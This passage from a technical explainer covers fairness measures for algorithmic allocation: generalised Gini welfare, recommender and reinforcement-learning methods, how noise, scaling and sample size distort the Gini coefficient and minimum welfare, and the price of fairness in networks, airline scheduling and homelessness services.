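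With five users, the weights from the worst-off to the best-off are 8/20, 6/20, 4/20, 2/20 and 0. Policy A scores 5.0, and would still score 5.0 if its top user's utility rose from 10 to 100 or fell to 9. Unlike the Gini coefficient, this objective does not reward levelling down, but it does not penalise lowering the top user's utility either. This probably matters less in an economy with taxes, where the top earner's extra income helps to pay for transfers to the others.

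Compared with an economy without taxes, the system raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%, which raised the product of the two by roughly 31%. If the top agent has no weight, this means the weighted average of the other agents' incomes rose, although total income fell. The product was also 16% higher than under the next-best policy, which used the economist Emmanuel Saez's formula for optimal taxes. On average, the system set a higher top tax rate than either that formula or a simulated version of US federal taxes. These results describe software agents in a simple world, so they are evidence that the objective is workable but not a guide to real tax rates.

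### Generalised Gini welfare

In 1981 the economist John Weymark studied the family of such weighted sums, called generalised Gini welfare. The weights can be any non-negative numbers that never increase from the worst-off user to the best-off.

Equal weights give the sum or the mean, and putting all the weight on the worst-off user gives the minimum. The Gini weights lie between these extremes. Another set halves the weight at each step up from the worst-off user. The last column of the table shows pair 1's chance of being matched in the seven-pair kidney exchange under each set of weights.

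| Weights for five users, worst-off first | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Pair 1's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal: 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 (÷ 5) | 7.0 | 6.4 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Gini: 9, 7, 5, 3, 1 (÷ 25) | 5.4 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Rescaled Gini: 8, 6, 4, 2, 0 (÷ 20) | 5.0 | 5.9 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Halving: 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 (÷ 31) | 4.3 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 1/2 |
| Minimum: 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1/2 |

Pair 1 gets a chance only if the weight on the worst-off user is larger than the next four weights combined. Making each weight half the one before just achieves this, since 64 is more than 32 + 16 + 8 + 4. No set of weights makes a compromise, such as Nash welfare's one-in-five chance, the only best answer. This is because generalised Gini welfare changes at a constant rate with *t* as long as the users stay in the same order, so it is highest at one end of the range.

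The minimum and the rescaled Gini each have at least one weight of zero, which is why some gains don't change them.

Do and Usunier describe the family in another way, using the running totals of the generalised Lorenz curve. Generalised Gini welfare is a weighted sum of those totals, where each total's weight is the difference between one user's weight and the next user's. Policy B's totals are 5, 11, 18, 25 and 32. The Gini weights give differences of 2/25 for the first four totals and 1/25 for the last, so the weighted sum is again 6.0.

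Do and Usunier show that, for recommendation systems that can randomise, any strictly decreasing positive weights produce a policy that passes the generalised Lorenz test, and every policy that passes is the best one for some set of weights. Maximising the sum of a fixed function of each user's utility, as Nash welfare does with logarithms, can't in general reach all of these policies.

### How Do and Usunier optimise it

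Do and Usunier apply this to recommendations of music, films and friends. Each user sees a ranked list, and higher items get more attention. A user's utility is the value of the recommended items to that user, weighted by attention. An item's utility is the total attention it gets from all users. The objective combines generalised Gini welfare for users and for items, with a parameter that sets the weight of each.

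The objective is hard to optimise because a user's weight depends on their rank. When two users swap places, their weights jump, and standard methods need an objective that changes smoothly. Researchers can avoid the jumps by rewriting the problem as a linear programme, but with 15,000 users and 15,000 items the programme would have trillions of variables.

The algorithm of Do and Usunier works in steps:

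1. Rank each user's items by how much the user is likely to enjoy them.
2. Work out every user's utility and every item's exposure, and put both lists in order.
3. Give each user and item a weight according to their position, but blend the weights of those whose utilities are close together. This smooths out the jumps.
4. Score each item for each user by multiplying its value to the user by the user's weight, then adding the item's own weight. The mixing parameter scales the two parts.
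5. Re-sort every user's list by these scores, and mix a little of the new ranking into the old one.
6. Reduce the blending slightly and return to step 2.

A film that few people have seen gets a larger weight, so it moves up the lists of users who would like it almost as much as a popular film. A badly served user also gets a larger weight, so their tastes count for more in step 4. The final policy picks at random among the rankings from all the rounds. Each round needs little more than one sort per user, so the method is practical for large systems.

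Do and Usunier tested their method on data from the music service Last.fm, with about 2,000 users and 2,500 artists, and from the film site MovieLens, with 15,000 users and 15,000 films. For any given level of inequality in exposure, it gave users more total utility than the methods they compared it with. When they set the weights to favour the worst-off quarter or half of users, it also gave those groups more utility than the other methods did. It again gave the best trade-offs in a test with 13,000 Twitter users, where the system recommended people to each other.

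They had expected their method to win because it optimised the same quantities they used to score the results. One competing method reduced the standard deviation of exposure instead of the Gini coefficient, so it naturally scored slightly worse on the latter. The tests are good evidence that the algorithm works as designed, but they do not show that users would find the recommendations fairer. The results also depend on the system's estimates of what people like being correct.

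A simpler version without the smoothing got stuck at a worse solution on the Last.fm data. On MovieLens, it reached the best solution but took longer.

### Agents that act over time

Reinforcement learning also tends to maximise a total, but some researchers maximise generalised Gini welfare instead. Weng did this for a simulated traffic light at a junction with eight lanes. The average wait rose 1.5%, from 420.72 to 427.05 time steps, but waits became much more even across lanes.

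Fairness can lower the total by much more, and training for it can also fail. In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents harvested four crops, each standing in for a user. PPO, a standard algorithm, earned 700 in total but almost nothing from its least-harvested crop. Training it on generalised Gini welfare raised earnings from the least-harvested crop to 52 and lowered the total to 483. Two other algorithms trained on the same objective still earned almost nothing from their least-harvested crop.

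Their main proposal is to steer the trained agent without changing it. A second, smaller network estimates how much each possible action would add to generalised Gini welfare, and the system makes actions with high estimates more likely. The network needs each user's total so far as an input, because the next unit should go to the user who has less. If two users have 10 and 2, for example, it should go to the second.

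In a simulation of sea otters and the abalone they eat, steering gave the scarcer species a larger population than ordinary training or training for fairness did. In the harvest test, steering raised PPO's total from 700 to 804 but left the least-harvested crop at 0.03. One likely reason is that steering multiplies the original agent's probabilities, so an action the agent almost never takes stays rare.

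Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation*, also avoid retraining. In their setting, a central program assigns resources, such as passengers to drivers, using each agent's estimate of its long-term benefit from every option. They add a bonus for options that would improve a chosen fairness measure, such as generalised Gini welfare. A further correction discourages agents who already have a lot from taking what others need. Kumar and Yeoh report better results than strong competing methods in ridesharing, homelessness prevention and job allocation.

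When generalised Gini welfare is used over time and outcomes are random, the welfare of users' expected rewards can differ from the expected value of welfare. Siddique and colleagues say they want to maximise the former, but their proof concerns the latter. In the earlier coin toss, one of two users gets 1 and the other gets 0, with weights of 3/4 and 1/4. Each user's expected reward is 0.5, so the welfare of the expected rewards is 0.5. But welfare after the toss is 0.25 whichever way the coin lands, so its expected value is 0.25. Judged by expected welfare, tossing the coin is no fairer than always giving the reward to the same user.

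## How far do both numbers depend on how utility is scaled and estimated?

The Gini coefficient and minimum welfare are both calculated from users' utilities. An evaluator must choose a scale, decide which users to include, and usually estimate the utilities from limited data. Any of these steps can change which algorithm looks fairer, even if no user's experience changes.

### Where the scale puts zero

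Suppose three users rate two playlists with one to five stars. They give the first playlist 2, 2 and 3 stars and the second 3, 4 and 5. The Gini coefficients are 0.095 and 0.111, so the first looks fairer. If an engineer stores the same ratings on a scale of 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the coefficients become 0.167 and 0.148, and the second playlist looks fairer.

Subtracting 1 from every utility doesn't change the gaps between users, but it lowers the total, which the Gini divides by. The first playlist's total falls from 7 to 4, a larger proportional drop than the second's, from 12 to 9. Minimum welfare ranks the second playlist higher both before and after the subtraction.

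Negative utilities cause a worse problem. If the office music ratings ran from −5 to 5, with 0 for music that a listener neither likes nor dislikes, Policy A's utilities of 10, 9, 8, 7 and 1 would become 5, 4, 3, 2 and −4, and the Gini coefficient would rise from 0.229 to 0.8. If zero were set at the old rating of 7, the utilities would add up to 0 and the coefficient would be undefined. If zero were set at the old rating of 8, the coefficient would be −1.6, which has no sensible meaning. Muñoz, Moya-Fernández and Álvarez-Verdejo (2023), in *Exploring and correcting the bias in the estimation of the Gini measure*, define the coefficient only for quantities that can't be negative.

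The Gini coefficient is also undefined when every utility is zero, because the formula then divides zero by zero. So the coefficient of 0 that Chang and colleagues give to a kidney lottery with no transplants is a convention.

The Gini therefore suits utilities with a natural zero, such as a chance of a transplant. Even then, the result depends on whether we count successes or failures. If a system makes errors for 1% of one group and 2% of another, the Gini of the error rates is 0.167 and the Gini of the success rates is 0.0025. *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (Howard, Laird and colleagues, 2022) uses error rates, compared across eight demographic groups for 126 algorithms. Error rates are a reasonable choice when the harm is a false arrest, but a reader who saw only the coefficient of 0.167 could not tell that errors were rare in both groups.

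Howard and colleagues also ask that a fairness measure still work when a group has no errors. Scientists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had proposed dividing the highest group's error rate by the lowest, but this ratio is undefined when the lowest rate is zero. The Gini coefficient works as long as at least one group has errors.

### Comparing one person's scale with another's

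Changing one person's units can reverse a ranking by minimum welfare, as in Mandal and Gan's example, and it can also change who counts as worst off. Under Policy B the ratings are 7, 7, 7, 6 and 5, so the fifth user is worst off. But suppose the fifth user rates nothing in the office's music collection above 5, while each of the others rates a favourite at 10. Policy B then gives the fifth user the best the collection can offer them.

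A common fix is to divide each user's utility by the highest utility that user could get. Policy B's utilities become 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 1. The fourth user is now the worst off, and the Gini coefficient rises from 0.0625 to 0.086.

Researchers who study recommender systems do this routinely. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Rampisela, 2025) describes NDCG, a standard score that compares the list a user gets with the ideal list for that user. Someone who would like only one film in the catalogue and finds it at the top scores 1, as does someone who would like fifty and gets ten of them in a list of ten.

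Dividing by the best assumes that the best available outcome is worth the same to everyone. Whether that is right for the fifth user depends on why they never rate anything above 5:

- They may be sparing with high ratings, in which case the division corrects for a habit.
- They may not care much about music, in which case it exaggerates what they gain or lose.
- The collection may contain nothing they like, in which case it makes a badly served person look perfectly served.

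We can't tell from the ratings alone which explanation is true. The last one matters most for fairness. A patient who can accept very few kidneys might have at most a 0.2 chance of a transplant under any policy. If they get that chance, their normalised utility is 1, so a patient who has a 0.5 chance but could have been certain of a transplant counts as worse off. Normalised utility is therefore a reasonable measure of how well an algorithm used its options, but a poor guide to who most needs help.

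Normalised utilities also depend on options that nobody chooses. If the office bought an album that the fifth user rated 10, that user's utility under Policy B would drop from 1 to 0.5, even though Policy B would still play the same music.

Some researchers instead divide utility by what a user is owed. Zaker uses entitlements, while Zahedi and Freeman (2026), in *Credit Fairness*, divide each person's utility by the amount they contributed to a shared pool of resources, such as computers. This avoids estimating anyone's best outcome, but it assumes that people deserve benefits in proportion to what they put in.

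### Who counts as a user

Averaging people into groups before computing either measure can hide most of the inequality. Rampisela gives an example with 912 recommender system users, split into groups of 11 and 901. The groups' average scores are 0.546 and 0.471. The Gini coefficient is 0.037 between those two averages, but 0.446 across the 912 individuals.

Rampisela chose these groups by hand to illustrate the point, but group scores also tended to hide unfairness between individuals across eight recommenders and three datasets, however the users were grouped. No group measure consistently ranked the recommenders in the same order as any individual measure, so the recommender that was fairest between groups was often not the fairest between individuals.

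The worst group's average can never be lower than the worst individual's utility, and it is usually much higher. Grouping observations also tends to lower the Gini coefficient, as *A discreet approach to study the distribution-free downward biases of Gini coefficient* (2013) describes. Replacing each person's utility with their group's average in effect transfers utility from the group's better-off members to its worse-off ones.

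Some tests of fairness-aware algorithms treat groups of people as users, such as the clusters in one test on sushi preferences. Peng and colleagues measure fairness between requests to a language model rather than between people, so a person who sends fifty requests counts fifty times as much as a person who sends one.

### Noise makes an equal system look unequal

Suppose an assistant succeeds at 70% of tasks for each of 100 users. The Gini is then 0 and the worst-off user's success rate is 0.7. An evaluator who doesn't know this tests the assistant on 20 tasks per user. By chance, some users will see 17 successes and others 11. The table shows the Gini and the worst-off user's success rate that the evaluator would measure on average, in this case and in two variations.

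| Users | Tasks per user | Measured Gini | Lowest measured rate | Average of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.51 |

Every difference here comes from luck. Ten times as many tasks reduce the measured Gini only to about a third of its value. The lowest rate also depends on the number of users, because with more users, someone is more likely to be very unlucky.

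Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same problem in measures of inequality between groups. They simulated 5,000 people split into 5 to 150 equal-sized groups and computed six common measures, including the gap between the best and worst groups. All six overstated the true differences, and the overstatement grew as the groups got smaller. An auditor could therefore conclude that a system was less fair across 40 languages than across 15 age groups even if the true differences were identical.

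The same reasoning applies to the Gini, which was not among the six. If two users have the same true rate, the difference between their measured rates averages zero. But the Gini uses the absolute difference, which averages above zero because it is never negative.

Lum and colleagues point out that if estimation error exaggerates a gap, developers may retrain the system to close it and make it less accurate for everybody.

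### Correcting for noise

Lum and colleagues' remedy takes the variance of the measured rates, which is their average squared distance from the mean, and subtracts the part expected from luck. For a success rate *p* measured on *n* tasks, that part is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. In the example with 100 users and 20 tasks, it is 0.7 × 0.3/20 = 0.0105, which is also the variance the evaluator would measure on average. The subtraction therefore leaves roughly zero, which is the true variance.

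Putting an interval around the result is harder. A popular method, the bootstrap, redraws the data at random many times and records how much the result varies. Lum and colleagues tried it on 100 groups of 50 people with identical true performance. In 1,000 attempts, their 95% intervals never contained the true value, even with the corrected variance. The measured rates already contain random error, and redrawing the data adds more. When they corrected for both sources of error, the intervals contained the true value 99.7% of the time. When the groups' true rates differed, the intervals contained the true value 15% of the time with no correction, 68% with one and 95% with both.

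Lum and colleagues also tested a model that predicts from 1994 US census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. The uncorrected intervals showed clear differences by race and age in how often the model recognised high earners, but the corrected intervals included zero. The model may still have treated the groups unequally. The oldest age group had only about 15 people in the test data, too few to tell. Leaving out such small groups would remove the noise, but Lum and colleagues warn that it could further marginalise the people in them.

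The Gini and the minimum have no correction as simple as this subtraction. An evaluator can instead simulate a perfectly equal system with the same numbers of users and tasks and compare its scores with the measured ones. In the example, a measured Gini of 0.09 would be almost no evidence of inequality. For the minimum, the evaluator can also retest the lowest-scoring users on new tasks. In the example, they would score about 0.7 the second time. If users' true utilities differ, retesting tends to overestimate the minimum, because the user who scored lowest on the first test may not truly be the worst off.

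*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) calculates a guaranteed margin of error instead. It compares classes of images, such as cats and cars, rather than users. Each class's score measures how much someone would have to alter its images before a classifier could change its answer. With 1,000 images in each of ten classes, there is 95% confidence that every score is within 0.069 of its true value, and therefore that the lowest score is within 0.069 of the true lowest.

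With this margin, the gap between two classes could be wrong by up to 0.138, which is more than the gap between the strongest and weakest class for 3 of Shah and colleagues' 17 classifiers. The same formula gives a margin of ±0.46 for 100 users with 20 tasks each, and reducing it to ±0.05 would take about 1,660 tasks per user. The formula is deliberately cautious, and Shah and colleagues say that finding tighter margins for the Gini and for the worst class is still an open problem.

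### Too few users make an unequal system look equal

The error goes the other way when an evaluator measures each user accurately but samples only a few of them. Suppose half of a service's users have a utility of 1 and the other half have 3, which gives a Gini of 0.25. If an evaluator picks two users at random, half the time they get one of each kind and a Gini of 0.25, and half the time they get two of the same kind and a Gini of 0. The average estimate is 0.125, half of the true value.

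Deltas (2003), in *The Small-Sample Bias of the Gini Coefficient*, showed that the coefficient is too low in small samples from three common income distributions, and argued that this bias is much more general. The usual correction multiplies the coefficient by *n*/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of people in the sample. This doubles the coefficient for a sample of two, so the average in the example becomes exactly 0.25. The correction reduces the error, but Deltas found that the corrected coefficient can still be too high or too low.

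This matters when an auditor compares inequality within groups of different sizes. If utilities in two groups come from the same distribution, with a true Gini of 0.3, a sample of five people from one group will have a Gini of about 0.24 and a sample of 500 from the other about 0.3, so the smaller group will look more equal just because it is smaller. Deltas applied the adjustment to shipping cartels and, after also allowing for differences between markets, found that the firms in large cartels were no more unequal in size than those in small ones.

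The small-sample correction is less necessary when the data already include every group. Howard and colleagues multiply the Gini coefficient by *n*/(*n* − 1) to correct for small samples, but their eight demographic groups are all the groups in the data, so the multiplication mainly raises the coefficient's maximum to 1.

Muñoz and colleagues tested the correction on samples of 50 people from distributions that economists use to model incomes. It worked well when very large incomes were rare. When a few people held most of the income, the corrected coefficient was still too low, because a small sample usually misses the few people at the top. Errors across the versions they tried were as large as 25%. They suggest further corrections that recompute the coefficient many times, either on redrawn data or with one person left out at a time. The simple correction is probably enough for success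 rates, which can't exceed 1, but it may not be enough for drivers' earnings or artists' streams.

A small sample distorts minimum welfare more than the Gini coefficient, and multiplying by a correction factor can't fix it. A survey of 100 people out of a million has a 1 in 10,000 chance of including the worst-off person, so its lowest score is usually higher than the true minimum. Testing few users therefore makes a system look fairer by both measures, while testing each user only a few times makes it look less fair. An evaluator with a fixed budget has to trade one error off against the other.

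### Averaging the worst tenth

Many researchers report the average utility of the worst-off 5% or 10% of users instead of the minimum. In the table above, when the number of users rises from 100 to 10,000, the lowest measured rate drops from 0.43 to 0.28, but the average of the worst tenth (last column) barely changes. One broken account or one very unlucky user also has little effect on this average. A random sample of 1,000 users can estimate it fairly well, because about 100 of them will come from the worst-off tenth.

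It still doesn't remove the noise within each user's score. It gives 0.52 for users whose true rate is 0.7, so the evaluator needs more tasks per user or a new test of the users who scored worst.

The average of the worst tenth belongs to the generalised Gini family, with equal weights on that tenth and none on anyone else. It lies between the mean and the minimum, and has some of the minimum's weaknesses. Gains to the other 90% don't change it, and neither do transfers among the worst-off tenth. With a million users, it could also stay high while a thousand people got nothing. If a single person's disaster matters, as it may in medicine, the minimum is still the right measure, despite its noise.

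### Before and after the lottery

When a policy chooses at random, we can compute the measures from users' expected utilities (what economists call the ex ante view), or compute them from what each user actually gets and then average the measures over the possible results (the ex post view). The table shows both for the two coin tosses from earlier, where a winner gets a utility of 1 and a loser gets 0, and for a policy that always favours the same user.

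| Policy | Gini, before | Gini, after | Minimum, before | Minimum, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coin picks one winner | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The coin decides whether both win or neither | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The same user always wins | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Siddique and colleagues prefer to measure beforehand, on the grounds that maximising the average welfare after the event can't guarantee fair treatment.

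That argument is strongest when the lottery is repeated for the same people. After 100 tosses, the luckier user will have won about 54 times and the other 46, so the Gini of their totals is about 0.04. But a kidney patient may get only one draw. In the exchange with seven patient–donor pairs, the lottery that is best for the worst-off pair gives that pair an expected utility of 0.5 before the draw. After the draw, the minimum utility is always 0, because both plans leave somebody without a kidney. An evaluator who measured utility only after the draw would find every lottery equally good for the worst-off pair.

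The same choice arises with services that people use repeatedly. Zahedi and Freeman describe three people who each contribute one unit of computing power per round to a shared pool. Two of them want 2 units in each of three rounds. The third wants nothing until the last round and then wants 6, so everyone wants 6 in total. Maximising the minimum separately in each round, as water-filling does, gives these results:

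| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Second person | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Third person | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In round 3 everyone gets the same amount, so the Gini for that round is 0. Over the three rounds the Gini is 0.22, and the third person, who lent their share to the others twice, never gets it back.

Zahedi and Freeman propose a rule that keeps track of lending and gives lenders priority later. Here the third person would get all 3 units in round 3, and everyone would finish with 3. But a rule that depends on past rounds can give people a reason to lie about what they need. Zahedi and Freeman prove that no rule can repay lenders in this way, waste nothing, treat people identically regardless of who they are, and always make honesty the best strategy.

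### Scores that can't reach 0 or 1

A Gini of 0.6 may be close to the lowest an algorithm could achieve, even though it sounds unequal. Rampisela studied this problem in recommender systems, looking at how evenly they share exposure among items such as songs or films. This part of the work is about fairness to items, not users.

Suppose a system recommends 10 songs to each of 50 users from a catalogue of 1,000, so it has 500 places to fill. The Gini coefficient is lowest, at 0.5, when 500 different songs appear once each and the other 500 never appear. It is highest, at 0.99, when everyone gets the same 10 songs. It can't reach 0, and it can't reach 1 because the system would have to fill every place with one song. Even with enough places for every song, 0 is impossible unless the number of places is a multiple of the number of songs.

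Rampisela's correction subtracts the lowest possible score from the actual score, then divides by the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores. A Gini of 0.6 then becomes (0.6 − 0.5)/(0.99 − 0.5), or about 0.2, which shows that the system did nearly as well as it could.

The size of the correction depends on the data. A Last.fm dataset with 1,859 users and 2,823 artists had plenty of places to fill, so the correction changed the best model's coefficient only from 0.781 to 0.775. For a given dataset and list length, the correction can't change which model ranks as fairest, because it rescales every score in the same way. It is mainly useful for comparing different services or judging whether a score is good.

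Several other measures had the same problem, and some had worse ones:

- One measure, based on entropy, takes the logarithm of each item's share of exposure, so it has no value if any item is never shown. It failed for all seven models on the Last.fm data. Rampisela fixed it by leaving out the items that were never shown.
- Another counts the items that get at least their fair share, rounded down. If there are fewer places than items, the fair share rounds down to zero and every system gets a perfect score. Rampisela could not fix this without turning it into a different measure.
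- A version of the Gini gives more weight to places near the top of the list. When a system ranks three items for two users, this version can only range from 0.037 to 0.156. Rampisela found exact limits only for cases where there are no more places than items.

Limits like these also apply to fairness between users, but they are harder to find because they depend on everything the algorithm could have done. In the seven-pair kidney exchange, no lottery has a Gini below 0.143 or a minimum above 0.5. The lottery that chooses each of the two plans half the time has a Gini of 0.159 on a range from 0.143 to 0.571, so its corrected score would be about 0.04. That score reasonably describes how well the lottery used its two plans, but it doesn't show that the programme might help more patients if it allowed longer chains of swaps or recruited more donors.

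## How much total utility can fairness cost?

The price of fairness is the fraction of the greatest possible total utility that an algorithm loses by choosing a fair policy. Among the music policies, A has the greatest total, 35. Choosing B, with a total of 32, loses 3/35, or 8.6%, and choosing C, with a total of 20, loses 15/35, or 42.9%. In the kidney exchange with four pairs, the lottery that is best for the worst-off pair lowers the expected number of transplants from 3 to 2.5, so its price of fairness is 16.7%.

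Calculating these figures requires knowing every option. A designer often has to choose a fairness rule before seeing the problems it will be applied to, and then needs to know how much total utility the rule could lose.

### Limits that depend only on the number of parties

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis answered this question for a wide class of problems in *The Price of Fairness* (2011). Their motivating example was air traffic. When bad weather reduces capacity, the US Federal Aviation Administration has to reassign take-off and landing slots. Researchers had designed many schedules that would cut total delay, but the agency had adopted hardly any of them, apparently because some airlines would have lost out.

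In their setting, a decision maker knows the utility each of *n* parties gets from every option and picks one of the resulting utility vectors. They assume that any mixture of two available vectors is also available, which is true whenever the decision maker can hold a lottery and counts expected utilities. Their simplest result also assumes that all parties have the same best achievable utility, which is the most a party could get if the decision maker ignored everyone else.

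They studied two rules. One is max-min fairness, the network engineers' name for leximin. The other is proportional fairness, which picks the policy with the highest Nash welfare. The name refers to the property mentioned earlier, that percentage gains never outweigh percentage losses when we switch from that policy to another. The price of fairness is then at most:

- 1 − 4*n*/(*n* + 1)² for max-min fairness, which simplifies to ((*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1))²
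- 1 − (2√*n* − 1)/*n* for proportional fairness, which simplifies to (1 − 1/√*n*)²

| Parties | Max-min fairness | Proportional fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.1% | 8.6% |
| 10 | 66.9% | 46.8% |
| 100 | 96.1% | 81.0% |

Both kidney examples meet the assumptions, since the best outcome for every pair is a certain transplant and the programme can hold a lottery. With seven pairs, max-min fairness can lose at most 56% of total utility and proportional fairness at most 39%. The actual losses are 25% and 10%.

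For every *n*, some problem reaches the limit for max-min fairness. Bertsimas and colleagues showed the same for proportional fairness only when *n* is a square number. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (Cao, Ding and Granot, 2023) settles the remaining cases and shows that the worst case for two parties is 6.7% rather than 8.6%.

### Why the loss grows

A computer network whose links form a line can reach the max-min limit. Suppose it has three links, each able to carry one unit of data. Three local users each need a different link, and two long-distance users each need all three. Total utility is greatest, at 3, when each local user gets a full link and the long-distance users get nothing. Max-min fairness gives all five users 1/3, so the total falls to 5/3, a loss of 44%.

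Every unit that a long-distance user gets takes a unit from each local user on the line. With 50 links, 50 local users and 49 long-distance users, the greatest total utility is 50. Max-min fairness gives everyone 1/50, for a total of 1.98. The loss is this large because about half of the users use 50 times as much capacity as the others for each unit they get.

Proportional fairness takes some account of that loss. With ten links, ten local users and 90 long-distance users, it gives each local user 1/10 and each long-distance user 1/100. The total is still only 1.9 instead of 10, the 81% loss shown in the table.

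### When the limits don't apply

Without lotteries, max-min fairness can eliminate nearly all the total utility, even with only two parties. Suppose a resource is worth 1 to whoever gets all of it, but only 0.01 to each party if they split it. Max-min fairness chooses the split, and the total falls from 1 to 0.02. Bertsimas and colleagues suggest that something similar can happen in mobile networks, where simultaneous transmissions interfere with each other. If the parties can toss a coin for the whole resource, each has an expected utility of 0.5, and the expected total stays at 1.

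The loss in total utility can also be larger when the parties' best achievable utilities are unequal. In the clinic with 102 hours of treatment, the greatest possible total is 102. Maximin spends 100 hours on the incurable patient, which lowers the total to 3, a loss of 97%. The 25% limit for three parties does not apply here because the incurable patient could get at most 1.02, while each of the others could get 102.

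Bertsimas and colleagues handle such cases by dividing each party's utility by the highest utility that party could get, then applying max-min fairness. Each patient then gets 34 hours, and total utility is 68.34, a loss of 33%. Their upper limit on the loss for this version of the problem is about 50%. The total improves, but the incurable patient's utility is 0.34 instead of 1.

Dividing each party's utility by the best it could get has the drawbacks described earlier, and Cao and colleagues rule it out for utilities such as years of life, minutes of delay or money. They also found that the worst-case loss of total utility is largest when one party's best possible utility is far above everyone else's.

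### α-fairness

Max-min and proportional fairness belong to a family called α-fairness, which Atkinson studied in 1970 as a way to express how much a society dislikes inequality. An α-fair policy maximises the sum over users of *u*^(1−α)/(1 − α), where *u* is a user's utility and the designer chooses α. At α = 1, where this formula would divide by zero, the policy maximises the sum of log *u* instead.

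At α = 0 the objective is the sum of utilities, at α = 1 it ranks policies as Nash welfare does, and as α grows without limit the chosen policy approaches the max-min fair one. If one user has half as much utility as another, a small gain to that user counts 2^α times as much as the same gain to the other, which is twice as much at α = 1 and 32 times as much at α = 5. Among the music policies, A scores highest when α is below about 0.51, and B scores highest above that. C never scores highest, because every user has higher utility under B.

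Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, extended their limits to the whole family. In the worst case, the share of the greatest total that remains shrinks roughly in proportion to *n*^(−α/(α+1)), which is 1/√*n* for Nash welfare and 1/*n* for max-min fairness. By their exact formula, the loss with 100 parties is at most 64% at α = 0.5, 81% at α = 1 and 90% at α = 2. Losses in network examples like the one above come very close to these limits.

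They also measured how far the worst-off party's utility falls below the highest minimum achievable. This loss shrinks as α rises. With four parties, the worst-case losses in total utility and in the minimum are both roughly 30% at α = 2, so a manager who cares equally about the two might choose that value.

### Four airlines on two stormy days

They tried this on data from 13 May 2005 and 27 July 2006, when bad weather disrupted flights across the United States. Their model scheduled about 4,000 flights by four airlines at 54 airports. An airline's utility was the number of minutes of delay a new schedule saved it, compared with the existing rule of assigning slots in the order of the original timetable. The table shows the results for 13 May 2005.

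| Objective | Airline 1 | Airline 2 | Airline 3 | Airline 4 | Total | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (α = 0) | 0 | 990 | 990 | 2,250 | 4,230 | 0% |
| α = 0.5 | 802.5 | 862.5 | 862.5 | 1,492.5 | 4,020 | 5.0% |
| Nash welfare (α = 1) | 892.5 | 922.5 | 922.5 | 1,215 | 3,952.5 | 6.6% |
| α = 2 | 930 | 945 | 945 | 1,087.5 | 3,907.5 | 7.6% |
| Max-min fairness | 967.5 | 967.5 | 967.5 | 967.5 | 3,870 | 8.5% |

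The utilitarian schedule gave Airline 1 no reduction. Max-min fairness gave all four airlines the same reduction and lowered total utility by 360 minutes out of 4,230. On the day in 2006, the utilitarian schedule gave two airlines no reduction, and max-min fairness lowered total utility by 5.6%. With four parties, the loss can be at most 36%.

The loss was much larger when delays were counted for passengers instead of flights. Max-min fairness then reduced total utility by 31% on the first day and 27% on the second. Only the definition of utility had changed. Two of the airlines carried about 1.6 times as many passengers per flight as the others, so the airlines' best achievable utilities were no longer equal, and the limit on the loss rose to about 53%. Two days are not much evidence about air traffic in general, but they show that losses above half the limit can occur outside invented examples.

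### Why losses are usually far below the limits

The worst cases arise only when helping some users uses up resources that many others could have had. Nguyen, Das and Garnett, in *Scarce Societal Resource Allocation and the Price of (Local) Justice* (2021), measured how often this happens in real data. They used estimates of how likely each of 13,940 households was to return to the homelessness system after receiving each of four services, such as emergency shelter or rapid rehousing. Each service had limited places.

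Under the assignment with the lowest total, 3,682 households were expected to return. Leximin, applied to the same probabilities, raised that to 3,774, or 2.5% more. In the worst case, leximin can multiply the total by the number of households. This happens only in the extreme case where it makes every other household almost certain to return in order to lower one household's probability from 1 to slightly below 1.

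A policy may not be worthwhile even if it reduces total utility only slightly. Leximin led to 92 additional returns and lowered the highest probability of return from 93.0% to 89.7%. Some households were likely to return whichever service they got, so leximin could do little for them. When Nguyen and colleagues instead applied leximin to each household's shortfall from its own best option, only ten more households were expected to return than under the assignment with the fewest expected returns, but the highest probability stayed at 93.0%. They warn that this rule can neglect people whom no service helps much.

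In simulations, the price of leximin was highest when most costs were either very low or very high. It was also usually higher when everyone ranked the services in the same order, because people then compete for the same places.

*Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (Glazner and Leshem, 2026) studies the opposite case, in which people's tastes are unrelated and each person's value for each item is an independent random draw from the same distribution. It proves that if very large values are rare enough, the price of max-min fairness tends to zero as the numbers of people and items grow in proportion.

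Suppose there are 1,000 people and 1,000 items, with a line connecting a person to an item whenever the person values it above some threshold. Max-min fairness can guarantee everyone that threshold exactly when each person can take a different item they are connected to. In a large random problem with *n* people and *n* items, this becomes possible once each line has a probability of about ln(*n*)/*n*, which is 0.7% here, so everyone can get an item roughly among their seven favourites. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, everyone can get a value of about 0.993 or more. No assignment can average more than 0.999, so fairness reduces total utility by less than 1%.

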